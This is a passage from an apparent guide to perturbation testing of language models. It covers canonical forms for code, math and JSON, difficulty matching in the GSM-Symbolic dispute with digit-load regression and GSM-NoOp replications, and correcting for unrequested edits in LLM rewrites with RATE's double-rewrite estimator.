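The way the researchers selected items adds to the loss. Each tool's baseline is 100% because they kept only methods that the tool had revised correctly at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a tool revises a method correctly in 10% of its attempts. It has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the method may well enter the test. But in a second round of ten attempts on the same method, unchanged, the tool has a 35% chance of failing every time. A second round without perturbations would measure how much of the loss comes from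 this selection. If the methods had also gone through the parser, that round would include the effect of the layout changes too.

All the perturbed versions came from the same framework, so comparing the perturbations gives a rough idea of these shared effects. LLaMA 3.3 70B lost 6.0% of its exact matches when a try-catch block surrounded the method, and 20.4% when the researchers negated if-conditions and swapped the branches. Unless the try-catch block makes the task easier, rewriting and retrying together should not account for a loss of much more than 6%. Most of the 20.4% loss would then come from swapping the branches. This estimate is approximate because the swap applies only to methods that contain an if-else statement, and those may be harder to revise.

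When scoring the answers, the researchers applied each perturbation to the correct revision as well as to the input, so that they compared a tool's output with a reference in the same form. Any test that scores by comparing text needs to match the reference to the input in this way, for both the canonical original and the perturbed version. Otherwise a model that copies its input's layout can fail because the reference has a different layout.

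### Testing the conversion

Before using a canonical form, the tester should check that a second conversion changes nothing and that the raw and converted items have the same parsed structure. In Python this takes three lines:

```python
canon = ast.unparse(ast.parse(raw))
assert ast.unparse(ast.parse(canon)) == canon
assert ast.dump(ast.parse(canon)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(raw))
```

The first assertion checks that a second pass leaves the text unchanged. If it doesn't, the serialiser has no single standard output, and a perturbed version that goes through one more pass than its original will pick up extra differences. The second assertion checks that the serialiser preserves structure, and would catch one that wrote `(a + b) * c` as `a + b * c`. Black, a widely used Python formatter, makes both checks by default.

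A conversion can lose information even when the structures before and after it match. Python's syntax tree omits comments, so the structure check passes even when the conversion deletes them. The tree also stores a number's value but not how the programmer wrote it, so `0x10`, which is hexadecimal for 16, comes back as `16`. In a test about number formats, this change would make the item useless.

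Comments can even contain the task description. Python prompts in HumanEval describe the task in a string inside the function, which is part of the syntax tree. In the JavaScript prompts that Rabbi and colleagues show, the description is a comment above the function. A conversion that dropped comments would leave the model with a function name and no instructions. The tester can catch this by comparing the comments extracted before and after the conversion.

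A third check confirms that the perturbed version differs from the canonical original only where the specification allows. For the renamed variable, a program splits both versions into Python tokens (names, operators and so on) and compares them one by one. The two lists must have the same length and differ only where one has `total` and the other has `amount`. The spaces and line breaks between the tokens must also match.

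This last check is necessary because a shared serialiser can still lay out the two versions differently. Many formatters limit line length. If `total` becomes `accumulated_total`, a line may exceed the limit, and the formatter will break it only in the perturbed version. The tester can choose a replacement of similar length or turn off the line limit. The comparison should also confirm that the two versions differ, since an item that the perturbation failed to change would count as evidence of robustness.

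An average similarity score cannot replace an exact comparison. For ReCode, Wang, Li and colleagues used CodeBLEU, a similarity measure for code, to compare each perturbed program with its original. CodeBLEU's syntax score was 1.00 for inserting empty lines and for splitting a long line in two. The score compares parsed structures, so it would be just as high if a tool had made these changes by accident.

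A code prompt that contains half a solution may stop in the middle of a loop, and a strict parser will reject it. The tester can instead convert and perturb the complete solution, then cut both versions after the same statement. If the perturbation adds or removes lines, cutting after the same line number would leave more of the solution in one prompt than in the other.

### Syntax trees, format-preserving trees and direct edits

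Writing code out from an abstract syntax tree is only one way to perturb it. Two other methods change less of the original text:

| Method | What a round trip preserves | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract syntax tree | The program's structure | Reordering or rewriting statements | New layout and lost comments |
| Format-preserving tree | Every character | Structural changes where comments or layout matter | Inserted code needs a layout of its own |
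| Direct edit to a text span | Every character outside the span | Renaming, replacing a number or string | Missed or misplaced edits |

A format-preserving tree, such as the one LibCST builds for Python, stores a program's spaces, comments and brackets along with its structure. If the tester parses a program into this kind of tree and writes it out unchanged, the result should match the raw text byte for byte, which is a stricter test than matching structures. The raw item can then serve as the baseline. But the method doesn't determine the layout of new code. To turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, a tool must add a line that sets the counter and another that increases it, and someone has to choose their layout. If the original code is indented by two spaces and the tool uses four, the new lines stand out.

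Direct edits also need a parser, but only to find the right places. A plain search for `total` would also match part of `subtotal` or a word inside a string, whereas the syntax tree shows which occurrences belong to the variable. The program then replaces the characters at those positions in the raw text. It should work from last to first, because a longer or shorter name shifts everything after it. Python's `ast` module counts positions in bytes, not characters. If the letter é, which takes two bytes, comes earlier on the line, an edit that treats the position as a character count lands one place too far to the right.

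For a simple renaming, direct edits are usually best, since they leave the comment, quotes and indentation in `bill` unchanged. They become fragile when a perturbation moves or rewrites whole statements. For those changes, generating both the original and the perturbed version from a syntax tree is safer, and it gives both the same layout conventions.

None of these methods finds a name that occurs outside the code. A question may include the phrase "the value of total", and an example in the description may call the function by name. Wang, Li and colleagues updated every reference in the prompt to a renamed function, and *Consistent or Sensitive?* renamed variables in the reviewer's comment too. Without this step, the question would still use the old name, which no longer appears in the code, and the item could become impossible to answer.

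### Mathematics, multiple-choice questions and JSON

The same procedure works for mathematical notation, but the parser must not evaluate the expressions. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, normally reads `2*x + 3*x` and returns `5*x`. If the item asks the model to simplify the expression, the canonical original then contains the answer. The tester can switch this evaluation off, and the canonical form should standardise only the notation, for example by writing every fraction the same way. A parser may also misread ambiguous notation. For example, f(x + 1) can mean a function applied to x + 1 or f multiplied by x + 1. The structure check will not reveal the mistake if the parser makes the same one both times, so the tester has to inspect such items by hand or leave them out.

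For a multiple-choice item, the structure can be a record with the question, the list of options and the content of the correct option. The serialiser assigns the letters and always uses the same layout. For the warfarin question from the previous section, the record stores the correct option as "INR", not "B". When a perturbation moves INR to the top of the list, the serialiser labels it A and the answer key changes to A. Options such as "Both A and C" refer to other options by letter, so the record must also store those references, or the tester must exclude the item from any test that changes the order.

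Reading a JSON item and writing it back with Python's standard library can change more than spacing. By default, the library writes é as the escape code `\u00e9`, and if a key occurs twice it keeps only the last value. Sorting the keys is a popular way to obtain a canonical form, but renaming a key can then change the order of the fields. If "price" is renamed to "cost" in `{"pens": 4, "price": 3}`, sorting produces `{"cost": 3, "pens": 4}`. The tester can prevent this by fixing the order in the canonical original and keeping that order in the perturbed version.

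### How much to standardise

A canonical form can remove too much. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in identifying a program's author after someone has disguised the code. The disguises are changes that leave the program's behaviour intact, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The paper's method, normalize-and-predict, converts every program to a normal form both before training the classifier and before using it.

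Two programs belong to the same group if a chain of permitted changes, each applied in either direction, connects them. The normal form is one fixed member of the group. Any member can serve, as long as every program in the group is converted to the same one. A program already in normal form must therefore be converted to itself, which explains the stability test.

Converting items to a canonical form loses useful information when it merges groups that ought to stay separate. Suppose half of the programs use a `for` loop and the other half an equivalent `while` loop. Author A wrote 90% of the `for` versions, and author B wrote 80% of the `while` versions. A classifier that can use the loop type can guess A for `for` loops and B for `while` loops, and will be right 85% of the time. If the canonical form turns every loop into a `while` loop, the classifier has to give one answer for all the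 programs. A wrote 55% of them (half of 90% plus half of 20%), so the best possible accuracy falls to 55%, although changing the loop type no longer affects the classifier's answer.

A canonical form that merges too many differences can erase the property a perturbation test is meant to vary. If the serialiser writes every loop as a `while` loop, a perturbation that turns `for` into `while` leaves the original and perturbed items identical, and the model appears robust. The canonical form should therefore merge only the differences that the specification defines as incidental. For a test of variable names, these might include indentation and quotation marks, but a test of indentation needs a form that preserves indentation.

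### Whether canonical text is a fair test

A common objection is that canonical text may be less natural than what people write, or less familiar to the model. For example, programmers don't normally paste code without comments and in a uniform style into a chat window, so a result on such code might not hold for ordinary code.

In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how layout affects language models by asking ten of them to fill in missing code in Java, Python, C++ and C#. As a control, they first put all the code into one standard style for each language. They then removed every space, line break and indentation they could without changing the syntax tree. In Python, where line breaks and indentation are part of the syntax, they removed only optional spaces.

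Accuracy did not fall significantly for any model in any language. The largest drop was 4.2 points, for Phi-3.5 on C++, and some scores rose, such as GPT-4o's on Python, from 66.4% to 71.5%. But each language had only 314 to 355 items, so a real drop of two or three points could have gone undetected. An incidental change of that size would matter to someone measuring a perturbation effect of three points.

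Removing only one element of the formatting sometimes lowered Gemini 1.5's score more than removing all of it. On Java, the model scored 67.9% both with standard formatting and with all optional formatting removed, but 62.8% with only the line breaks removed. On C#, it scored 77.4% with standard formatting, 76.4% with all optional formatting removed, and 71.3% with only the spaces removed. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rarer in training data. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o showed no significant difference between partial and complete removal, so the weakness may be specific to Gemini 1.5. Still, a tester choosing a canonical form has good reason to prefer a complete, widely used style to whatever mixture a serialiser produces.

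*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion for translation from C to Rust. The study applied 51 perturbations, including reformatting with standard tools and deleting comments, to 50 C files, and ran the unperturbed files 20 times. Under most perturbations, GPT-4o mini's success rate stayed close to its average on the unperturbed files. But the system returns error messages to the model and lets it try again, which can hide mistakes on the first attempt. Averaged over random sets of perturbations, the success rate matched the unperturbed rate when the model had up to five tries and was one point lower when it had a single try.

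These findings make a large familiarity effect less likely for code, but they come from particular models and tasks. Pan and colleagues also began with code they had already standardised, so their comparison does not measure the effect of standardising it.

#### The three-arm design

A tester can measure that effect directly by giving the model three versions of every item: the raw text, the canonical original (the control version) and the canonical version with the perturbation. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about Python functions, and the perturbation renames a variable:

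| Version | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 410 | 82% |
| Canonical | 400 | 80% |
| Canonical, variable renamed | 385 | 77% |

The first two rows differ by two points, which is the effect of the conversion, including any loss from unfamiliar text. The last two rows differ by three points, which is the effect of the new name in canonical code.

Whether these differences could be chance depends on how many items changed. Between the raw and canonical versions, the model went from right to wrong on 22 items and from wrong to right on 12. The standard deviation of the net change is about √34, or six items, so the net loss of ten could be chance. With the renaming, the model lost 25 items and gained 10. That net loss of 15 is two and a half standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance. The 34 changed items also show that the conversion affected the model's answers more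 than the two-point difference suggests.

If the conversion has a larger effect, the tester should find out which part of it is responsible. Suppose a second serialiser uses the same layout but keeps the comments, and the model gets 408 of those items right. Keeping the comments then recovered most of the ten lost items, which suggests that the model needed the information in them and that the layout had little effect. The tester should switch to the second serialiser and repeat the renaming there. A large drop can also mean that the new layout disturbed the model's recall of memorised items, in which case the raw score was too high. Trying the same conversion on newly written items would help to separate the two explanations.

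Layout and naming can still interact even when the conversion effect is small. For a renaming, the tester can check for this by making a fourth version, with the name edited directly in the raw text. If the model gets 396 of those items right, the new name lowers its score by 14 items in raw code and 15 in canonical code, so the result holds in both. Some perturbations have no such fourth version. For example, when a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, the added lines have no original layout to preserve.

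## Templates and inserted sentences: keeping difficulty constant

A canonical form keeps an item's layout constant, but not its difficulty. If a script changes "4 pens at 3 dollars each" to "47 pens at 38 dollars each", Mia's problem still takes one multiplication and the spacing stays the same. But 47 × 38 is harder than 4 × 3, so a model may read the new version correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. An inserted sentence can also add difficulty, because it makes the problem longer and may make the question unclear.

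Differences in difficulty can obscure the property a tester wants to measure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered the reasoning that models write out before answering and recorded how often the error carried through to the answer. The study changed either numbers or text, and tried both kinds of change on easy and hard tasks. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by these factors, and the kind of change accounted for 0.8%. The share for difficulty is large because the tasks differed widely in difficulty, but a study that had, for example, changed numbers only on easy tasks and text only on hard ones could have mistaken one effect for the other.

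### How Apple's researchers built GSM-Symbolic

The best-documented dispute over difficulty concerns school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates, which keep each problem's story but replace its names and numbers with slots. Each numerical slot has a range of permitted values, and further conditions keep the problem sensible, for example by requiring a whole-number answer. The researchers filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants, or 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

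Programs checked that no original value remained in a template, and that putting the original values back satisfied the template's conditions and gave the original answer. People then read ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks are good at finding broken questions, but a question can pass all of them and still be harder than the original.

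Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the 100 original problems. Gemma2-9b-it, for instance, fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. When the researchers added clauses that required further calculation, Gemma2-9b-it fell to 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two. However, o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, stayed between 92% and 96% throughout. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. They also concluded that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

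### Harder numbers in the variants

The paper's example template is about a child's toys. The problem gives the number of blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and the total after someone adds a tube of bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of balls.

| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
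| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

The template cannot produce the original problem, because the original total and answer both lie outside the ranges the template allows. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov pointed this out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a critique on the ICLR Blogposts site. They estimated how much the larger numbers reduce accuracy by giving two models plain addition problems of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two figures were 98.2% and 99.0%.

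Phi-3.5-mini's 4.5-point difference is close to its entire 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. But the difference comes from one template, and the models in the benchmark wrote out their working, which may make the sums easier.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic themselves. They wrote that they had kept the ranges close to the originals, widening them slightly to find enough valid values for 50 variants. They also extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This difference grows over several steps. If a problem takes four independent steps, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. That gap of 2.3 points would explain part, but probably not most, of the model's drop of about eight points.

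### The statistical criticism and Apple's reply

Ivanova and colleagues also questioned whether the scores had varied or fallen by more than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had highlighted the variation across the 50 test sets, where Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points. Suppose the model has an 82% chance of answering any question correctly. Its score on 100 independent questions then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or 3.8 points. Fifty such scores typically span about four and a half standard deviations, or 17 points, so the observed variation is no larger than chance would produce.

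To measure the drop, they compared each model's score on the originals with its average on the variants. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

Two of these four significant results may come from errors in Apple's table. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b, the one model that seemed to improve, also has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version. When other researchers later reran the test, Gemma-7b scored almost the same on originals and variants, and Llama3-8b scored lower on the variants.

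Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They had used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score and treats the original score as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's variant scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or about half a point. A gap of one point therefore counts as significant. But the original score comes from a single version of 100 problems, and chance could easily have moved it by three points. The researchers acknowledged that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

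They rejected those assumptions, however. They argued that a solver that understands a problem should get it right whatever names appear in it, and one that doesn't should always get it wrong, so neither solver's answers would vary like coin tosses. But changing only the names made Gemma2-9b fail some problems it had solved in their original form. This is fair evidence of inconsistency, because names do not affect the arithmetic. A model can be inconsistent on single items without its average accuracy falling, though, and this inconsistency does not explain why accuracy fell further when the numbers changed.

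### Digit load and the mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and compared all the whole numbers in the original problems with all those in the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. At some size, then, the share of numbers up to that size differs by 12 percentage points, as it would if 70% of the numbers in the originals but only 58% in the variants were 50 or less. They calculated a p-value below 0.001 by treating every number as independent, although variants of the same template draw their numbers from the same ranges. The 0.12 gap does not depend on that assumption.

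To adjust for the shift, they gave each problem a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

digit load = Σ log₁₀(n)

Making a number ten times as large adds one digit and raises the load by one. The numbers in the original toy problem, 31, 8, 9 and 62, give a load of 5.1. One of the benchmark's variants has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys, which gives 7.4. On this variant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 got 158 instead of 148 when it added the first three numbers. It then subtracted the total of 238 from that sum, instead of the reverse, got −80 and answered that the problem contained an error. Only the first of these is a mistake in arithmetic, so a single wrong answer can mix the two kinds of failure.

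The digit load then enters a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups of related items. Długosz and colleagues fitted it separately for each language model:

`Correct ~ Variant + digit load + (1|template)`

- `Correct` is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.
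- `Variant` is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. Its coefficient estimates how much worse the model does on variants than on originals with the same digit load.
- `digit load` is the problem's load minus the average load. Its coefficient estimates how the odds change with each additional unit.
- `(1|template)` gives every template its own baseline, because some problems are hard in all their versions. It also prevents 50 variants of one problem from counting as 50 unrelated problems.

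The coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios. For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit of digit load multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.74. The toy variant has 2.2 more units than its original, which multiplies the odds by 0.74^2.2, or about 0.52. If the model would solve the original 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), it would solve the variant about 82% of the time (odds of about 4.6 to 1).

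This regression assumes that `Variant` has the same effect in every template, which is unlikely. To get more reliable uncertainty estimates, the researchers drew 2,000 random samples of templates, keeping each template's original and all its variants together, and refitted the regression to each sample.

### What the adjustment changed

Without the digit load, eight of the 20 models had a significant `Variant` effect. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one significant result would turn up by chance on average. After a correction for the number of tests, only the effect for phi-2 remained significant. The eight models, before that correction, look like this:

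| Model | Accuracy, originals → variants | Odds ratio for `Variant` (p) | After adjusting for digit load (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% → 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
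| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% → 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% → 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

Adjusting for digit load removed significance for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. None of them lost the whole effect, however. On the logarithmic scale, the adjustment removed about half of it for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, whose estimates were already so close to the threshold that a small reduction made them nonsignificant. Larger numbers therefore explain a good part of the effect in some models but little or none of it in others, such as gemma-2-9b, whose effect grew slightly after the adjustment.

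The 12 models without a significant effect are not necessarily robust either, because a test with only 100 originals can miss a drop of several points. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change over all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. These 19 results are not independent, since the models answered the same problems and many belong to the same families. Ivanova and colleagues tried to allow for shared families in the original data by testing only seven models, one from each family. The fall was just significant when they used the largest model in each family (p = 0.047) and just short of significant when they used the smallest (p = 0.078). A modest overall fall seems likely, but it is unclear from these data whether leaked originals or harder variants caused it.

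Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write a Python function for an interpreter to run, so that the models didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. With this prompt, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its drop of 20 points disappeared. Digit load no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models. This supports the arithmetic explanation for phi-2, but the new prompt also changed the format and the task. For most of the other models, rewording the solved examples was enough to make the `Variant` effect insignificant, even without an interpreter.

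The digit load is a rough measure because it ignores fractions, decimals, numbers in words, the results of intermediate steps and the way a tokeniser splits long numbers. If a template replaced "three" with "3", the load would rise although the value had not changed. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The rerun left out larger models such as GPT-4o, which scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants in Apple's own data and so had almost no drop to explain. The rerun also gave quite different scores for some models, such as 24% instead of 46% for gemma-2-2b on the originals, perhaps because of changed model files or details of the prompt. An original score from one of these studies is therefore not comparable with a variant score from the other.

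### Clauses that should not matter

Apple's most quoted result comes from a second dataset, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), in which each problem contains an extra clause that should not affect the calculation. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp for GPT-4o, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. This drop was large enough for Ivanova and colleagues to find it significant in all 25 models, unlike the drop from new numbers.

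Some of the clauses may have been ambiguous, so the size of the drop does not show that the models reasoned badly. People usually mention a fact in a problem because it matters. Another printed example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key leaves out the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" to mean that the donation should count. A third example asks what a customer should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Here o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10%, which is much harder to defend.

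#### The 2026 replication

A replication in March 2026 tested the ambiguity explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp data, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template. They discarded malformed output, leaving 945 items. Accuracy on these items fell about as far as in Apple's study.

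GPT-5.5 then labelled every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It accepted, for example, a clause about a worker's unpaid days off in an earlier month. It rejected one in which a review found that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were worth only two, because someone counting the player's points might correct the total. Only 117 of the 945 items (12.4%) passed. Accuracy on those items fell by zero to two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

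The audit was not very reliable. Claude Opus also labelled the clauses and accepted 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the drop was indistinguishable from zero on either auditor's selection, so the main result does not depend on using the stricter auditor.

With 117 items and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about two points, and more if several items share a template. The replication can therefore rule out a 30-point drop on the audited items but could easily miss a drop of three or four points. A language model may also label a clause as ambiguous because language models tend to act on it, and removing such clauses removes the failures that the test is meant to find. Human solvers could settle whether a clause is fair. If nearly all of them ignore a clause that models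 act on, the clause is fair and the models are wrong to act on it.

Apple has not published the original data, so nobody outside the company can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. The new clauses produced a similar drop before the audit, so the two sets are plausibly alike, though quite different sets could also produce similar drops.

#### Evidence that ambiguity is not the whole explanation

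Ambiguity probably explains only part of the drop in GSM-NoOp scores for small models from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, and each solution ignored the extra clause. A model that had only misunderstood how to treat such clauses could have learned to ignore them from these examples. Llama-3-8B's score did not improve, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

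Newer models can also lose accuracy when problems include irrelevant details. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of Bangla-language problems for grades 6 to 8, added one to four such details to each problem. With two details, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% of their accuracy. The details also made the problems longer, so this figure alone does not separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length.

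In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) recreated GSM-NoOp with human review and made a control set that replaces each distracting clause with a neutral description of the same token length, containing the same numbers. The control set shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the extra text and digits. Inside Llama-3.3-70B, they traced the failures to a group of attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. Strengthening some of these heads corrected about half of the failures. This locates where the model chooses the wrong operations, but it does not show whether the clause gave the model a good reason to choose them.

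### Matching difficulty before running the models

Some testers make the items harder on purpose. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to raise their difficulty and reports the loss in accuracy as a measure of robustness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 16.67% to 3.33% on AIME-24, a set of olympiad-style problems, losing 80% of its score. This is a legitimate result about harder problems, but it cannot measure sensitivity to the alteration alone, because a model unaffected by altered wording would also lose accuracy on harder problems.

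When difficulty is not the target property, the tester should list everything that could make an item harder and decide how to hold each part constant. For school mathematics, the list might look like this:

| Source of difficulty | What to measure | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of numbers | Digits in the given numbers, the intermediate results and the answer | Use replacements with the same number of digits |
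| Kind of number | Whole number, fraction or decimal; digits or words | Keep the kind and the notation |
| Carrying and borrowing | Number of carries and borrows in the solution | Reject variants with a different number |
| Length of the solution | Number of operations | Keep the operations fixed in the template |
| Plausibility | Whether such a quantity makes sense in the story | Set ranges to suit the object |
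| Length of the text | Tokens | Compare with neutral text of the same length |

Not every source of difficulty affects every model. In the addition test by Ivanova and colleagues, both models were less accurate when the numbers had more digits, but carrying had a clear effect only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The next step is to draw replacement values from the same distribution as the originals. A single problem has only one original value per slot, so the tester can draw from the values that similar quantities take across the whole benchmark, or match each value's number of digits. For the toy problem, 42 blocks, 7 animals, 6 rings and 71 toys are a good match. As in the original, the digit load is 5.1, the two additions involve one carry in total, the subtraction involves one borrow, and the answer, 16, has two digits. The template should also be able to produce the original problem, and a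 script can test this by checking that every original value falls within its slot's range.

Conditions such as divisibility can shift the distribution again because they reject some values more often than others. The tester therefore has to compare the values that remain, not the ranges they were drawn from. If too few remain, making fewer variants is better than widening the ranges. If every version of a problem has the same amount of chance variation, the variance of the comparison between one original and k variants is proportional to 1 + 1/k, which is 1.2 for five variants and 1.02 for 50. Ten times as many variants would reduce the standard error by only 8%, so adding templates would help far more.

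Testers should compare the distributions before testing any model on the items, while the items are still easy to change. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the pooled numbers is a start, but it can miss a template whose numbers grew if those in another shrank. A comparison within each template, such as the variants' average digit load minus the original's, would flag the toy problem. A limit on the size of the difference is also better than a p-value, since with 5,000 variants even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The tester can also give the model the calculations without the stories. If it gets fewer of them right for the variants than for the originals, the numbers are not equally hard for that model.

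Regression should come last, for differences that the tester could not remove. It can adjust only for measured differences, and it works poorly where the two sets do not overlap. In Apple's toy template, the answer is at least 85 in every variant and 14 in the original. Because no variant has a small answer, the model's performance on such a variant has to be estimated from other templates. Matching the values in advance makes that estimate unnecessary.

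A test of inserted clauses should compare three versions of each problem: the original, the original with a neutral clause, and the original with a distracting clause. For Mia's pens, the neutral clause might be "The shop is on floor 2" and the distracting one "Of these, 2 are shorter", with the wording adjusted so that both have the same number of tokens. Suppose a model solves 475 of 500 originals, 468 with neutral clauses and 440 with distracting ones. Extra text and digits account for seven of the 35 lost items, and the content of the distracting clauses accounts for the other 28. If an audit removes some of the clauses, all three scores must come from the remaining items, because those may be easier or harder than the full set. A test of length alone needs its own length target. Golsefid, for example, assigns padded problems to levels by the ratio of their new length to the old.

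## Perturbing with a language model and correcting for its unrequested edits

Rules and templates can rename a variable or replace a number, but no simple rule can make a paragraph more formal or change a question's sentence structure. Testers ask a language model to make these changes instead. The model usually makes the requested change, but it also makes others, such as correcting typos or tidying the layout.

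A model makes extra edits because it generates the whole text again, whereas a human editor can change one word and leave the rest alone. At each step, the model's training favours standard spelling, tidy layout and familiar phrasing. An instruction to change nothing else makes faithful copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), models asked to fix grammar with no limit on their edits routinely add changes that only make the text more fluent.

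Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured these habits on 86 student essays from 2021. Three models revised the essays using an expert's written feedback. Even when told to make only minimal edits, they used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays with the same feedback, the share of each word class typically changed by less than 5%. Asking only for grammar corrections didn't protect the content either. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku reversed the comparison.

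All three models pushed the essays in a similar direction, so a larger test set would not average these errors away. If tidying raises a model's score by two points, it will do so whether the test set has 100 items or 10,000.

Reading a sample of rewrites is a good way to confirm that the requested change happened, but it works less well for finding unrequested changes that matter, because almost every sentence differs from the original and a reader can't tell which differences will affect the tested model. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "all streams" for "some streams". Four judge models decided whether each passage had kept its meaning. They approved the same planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the sentences around it. The judges were models, so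 these figures don't measure how much a human reader would miss. A separate review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one in 20.

### RATE and the double rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for the extra edits without having to find them, by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. They developed this for reward models, which give a chatbot's responses numerical scores that guide its training. The method estimates how much the score depends on one attribute of the response, such as its length or whether its sentiment is positive.

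The naive estimator subtracts the average reward of responses without the attribute from the average reward of responses with it. If the responses without it contain more typos, this difference includes the effect of the typos.

The other two estimators use a model to switch the attribute on or off. Let R(y) be the reward of a response y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. Each estimator averages one of these differences over all the responses:

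| Estimator | If the response has the attribute | If it lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

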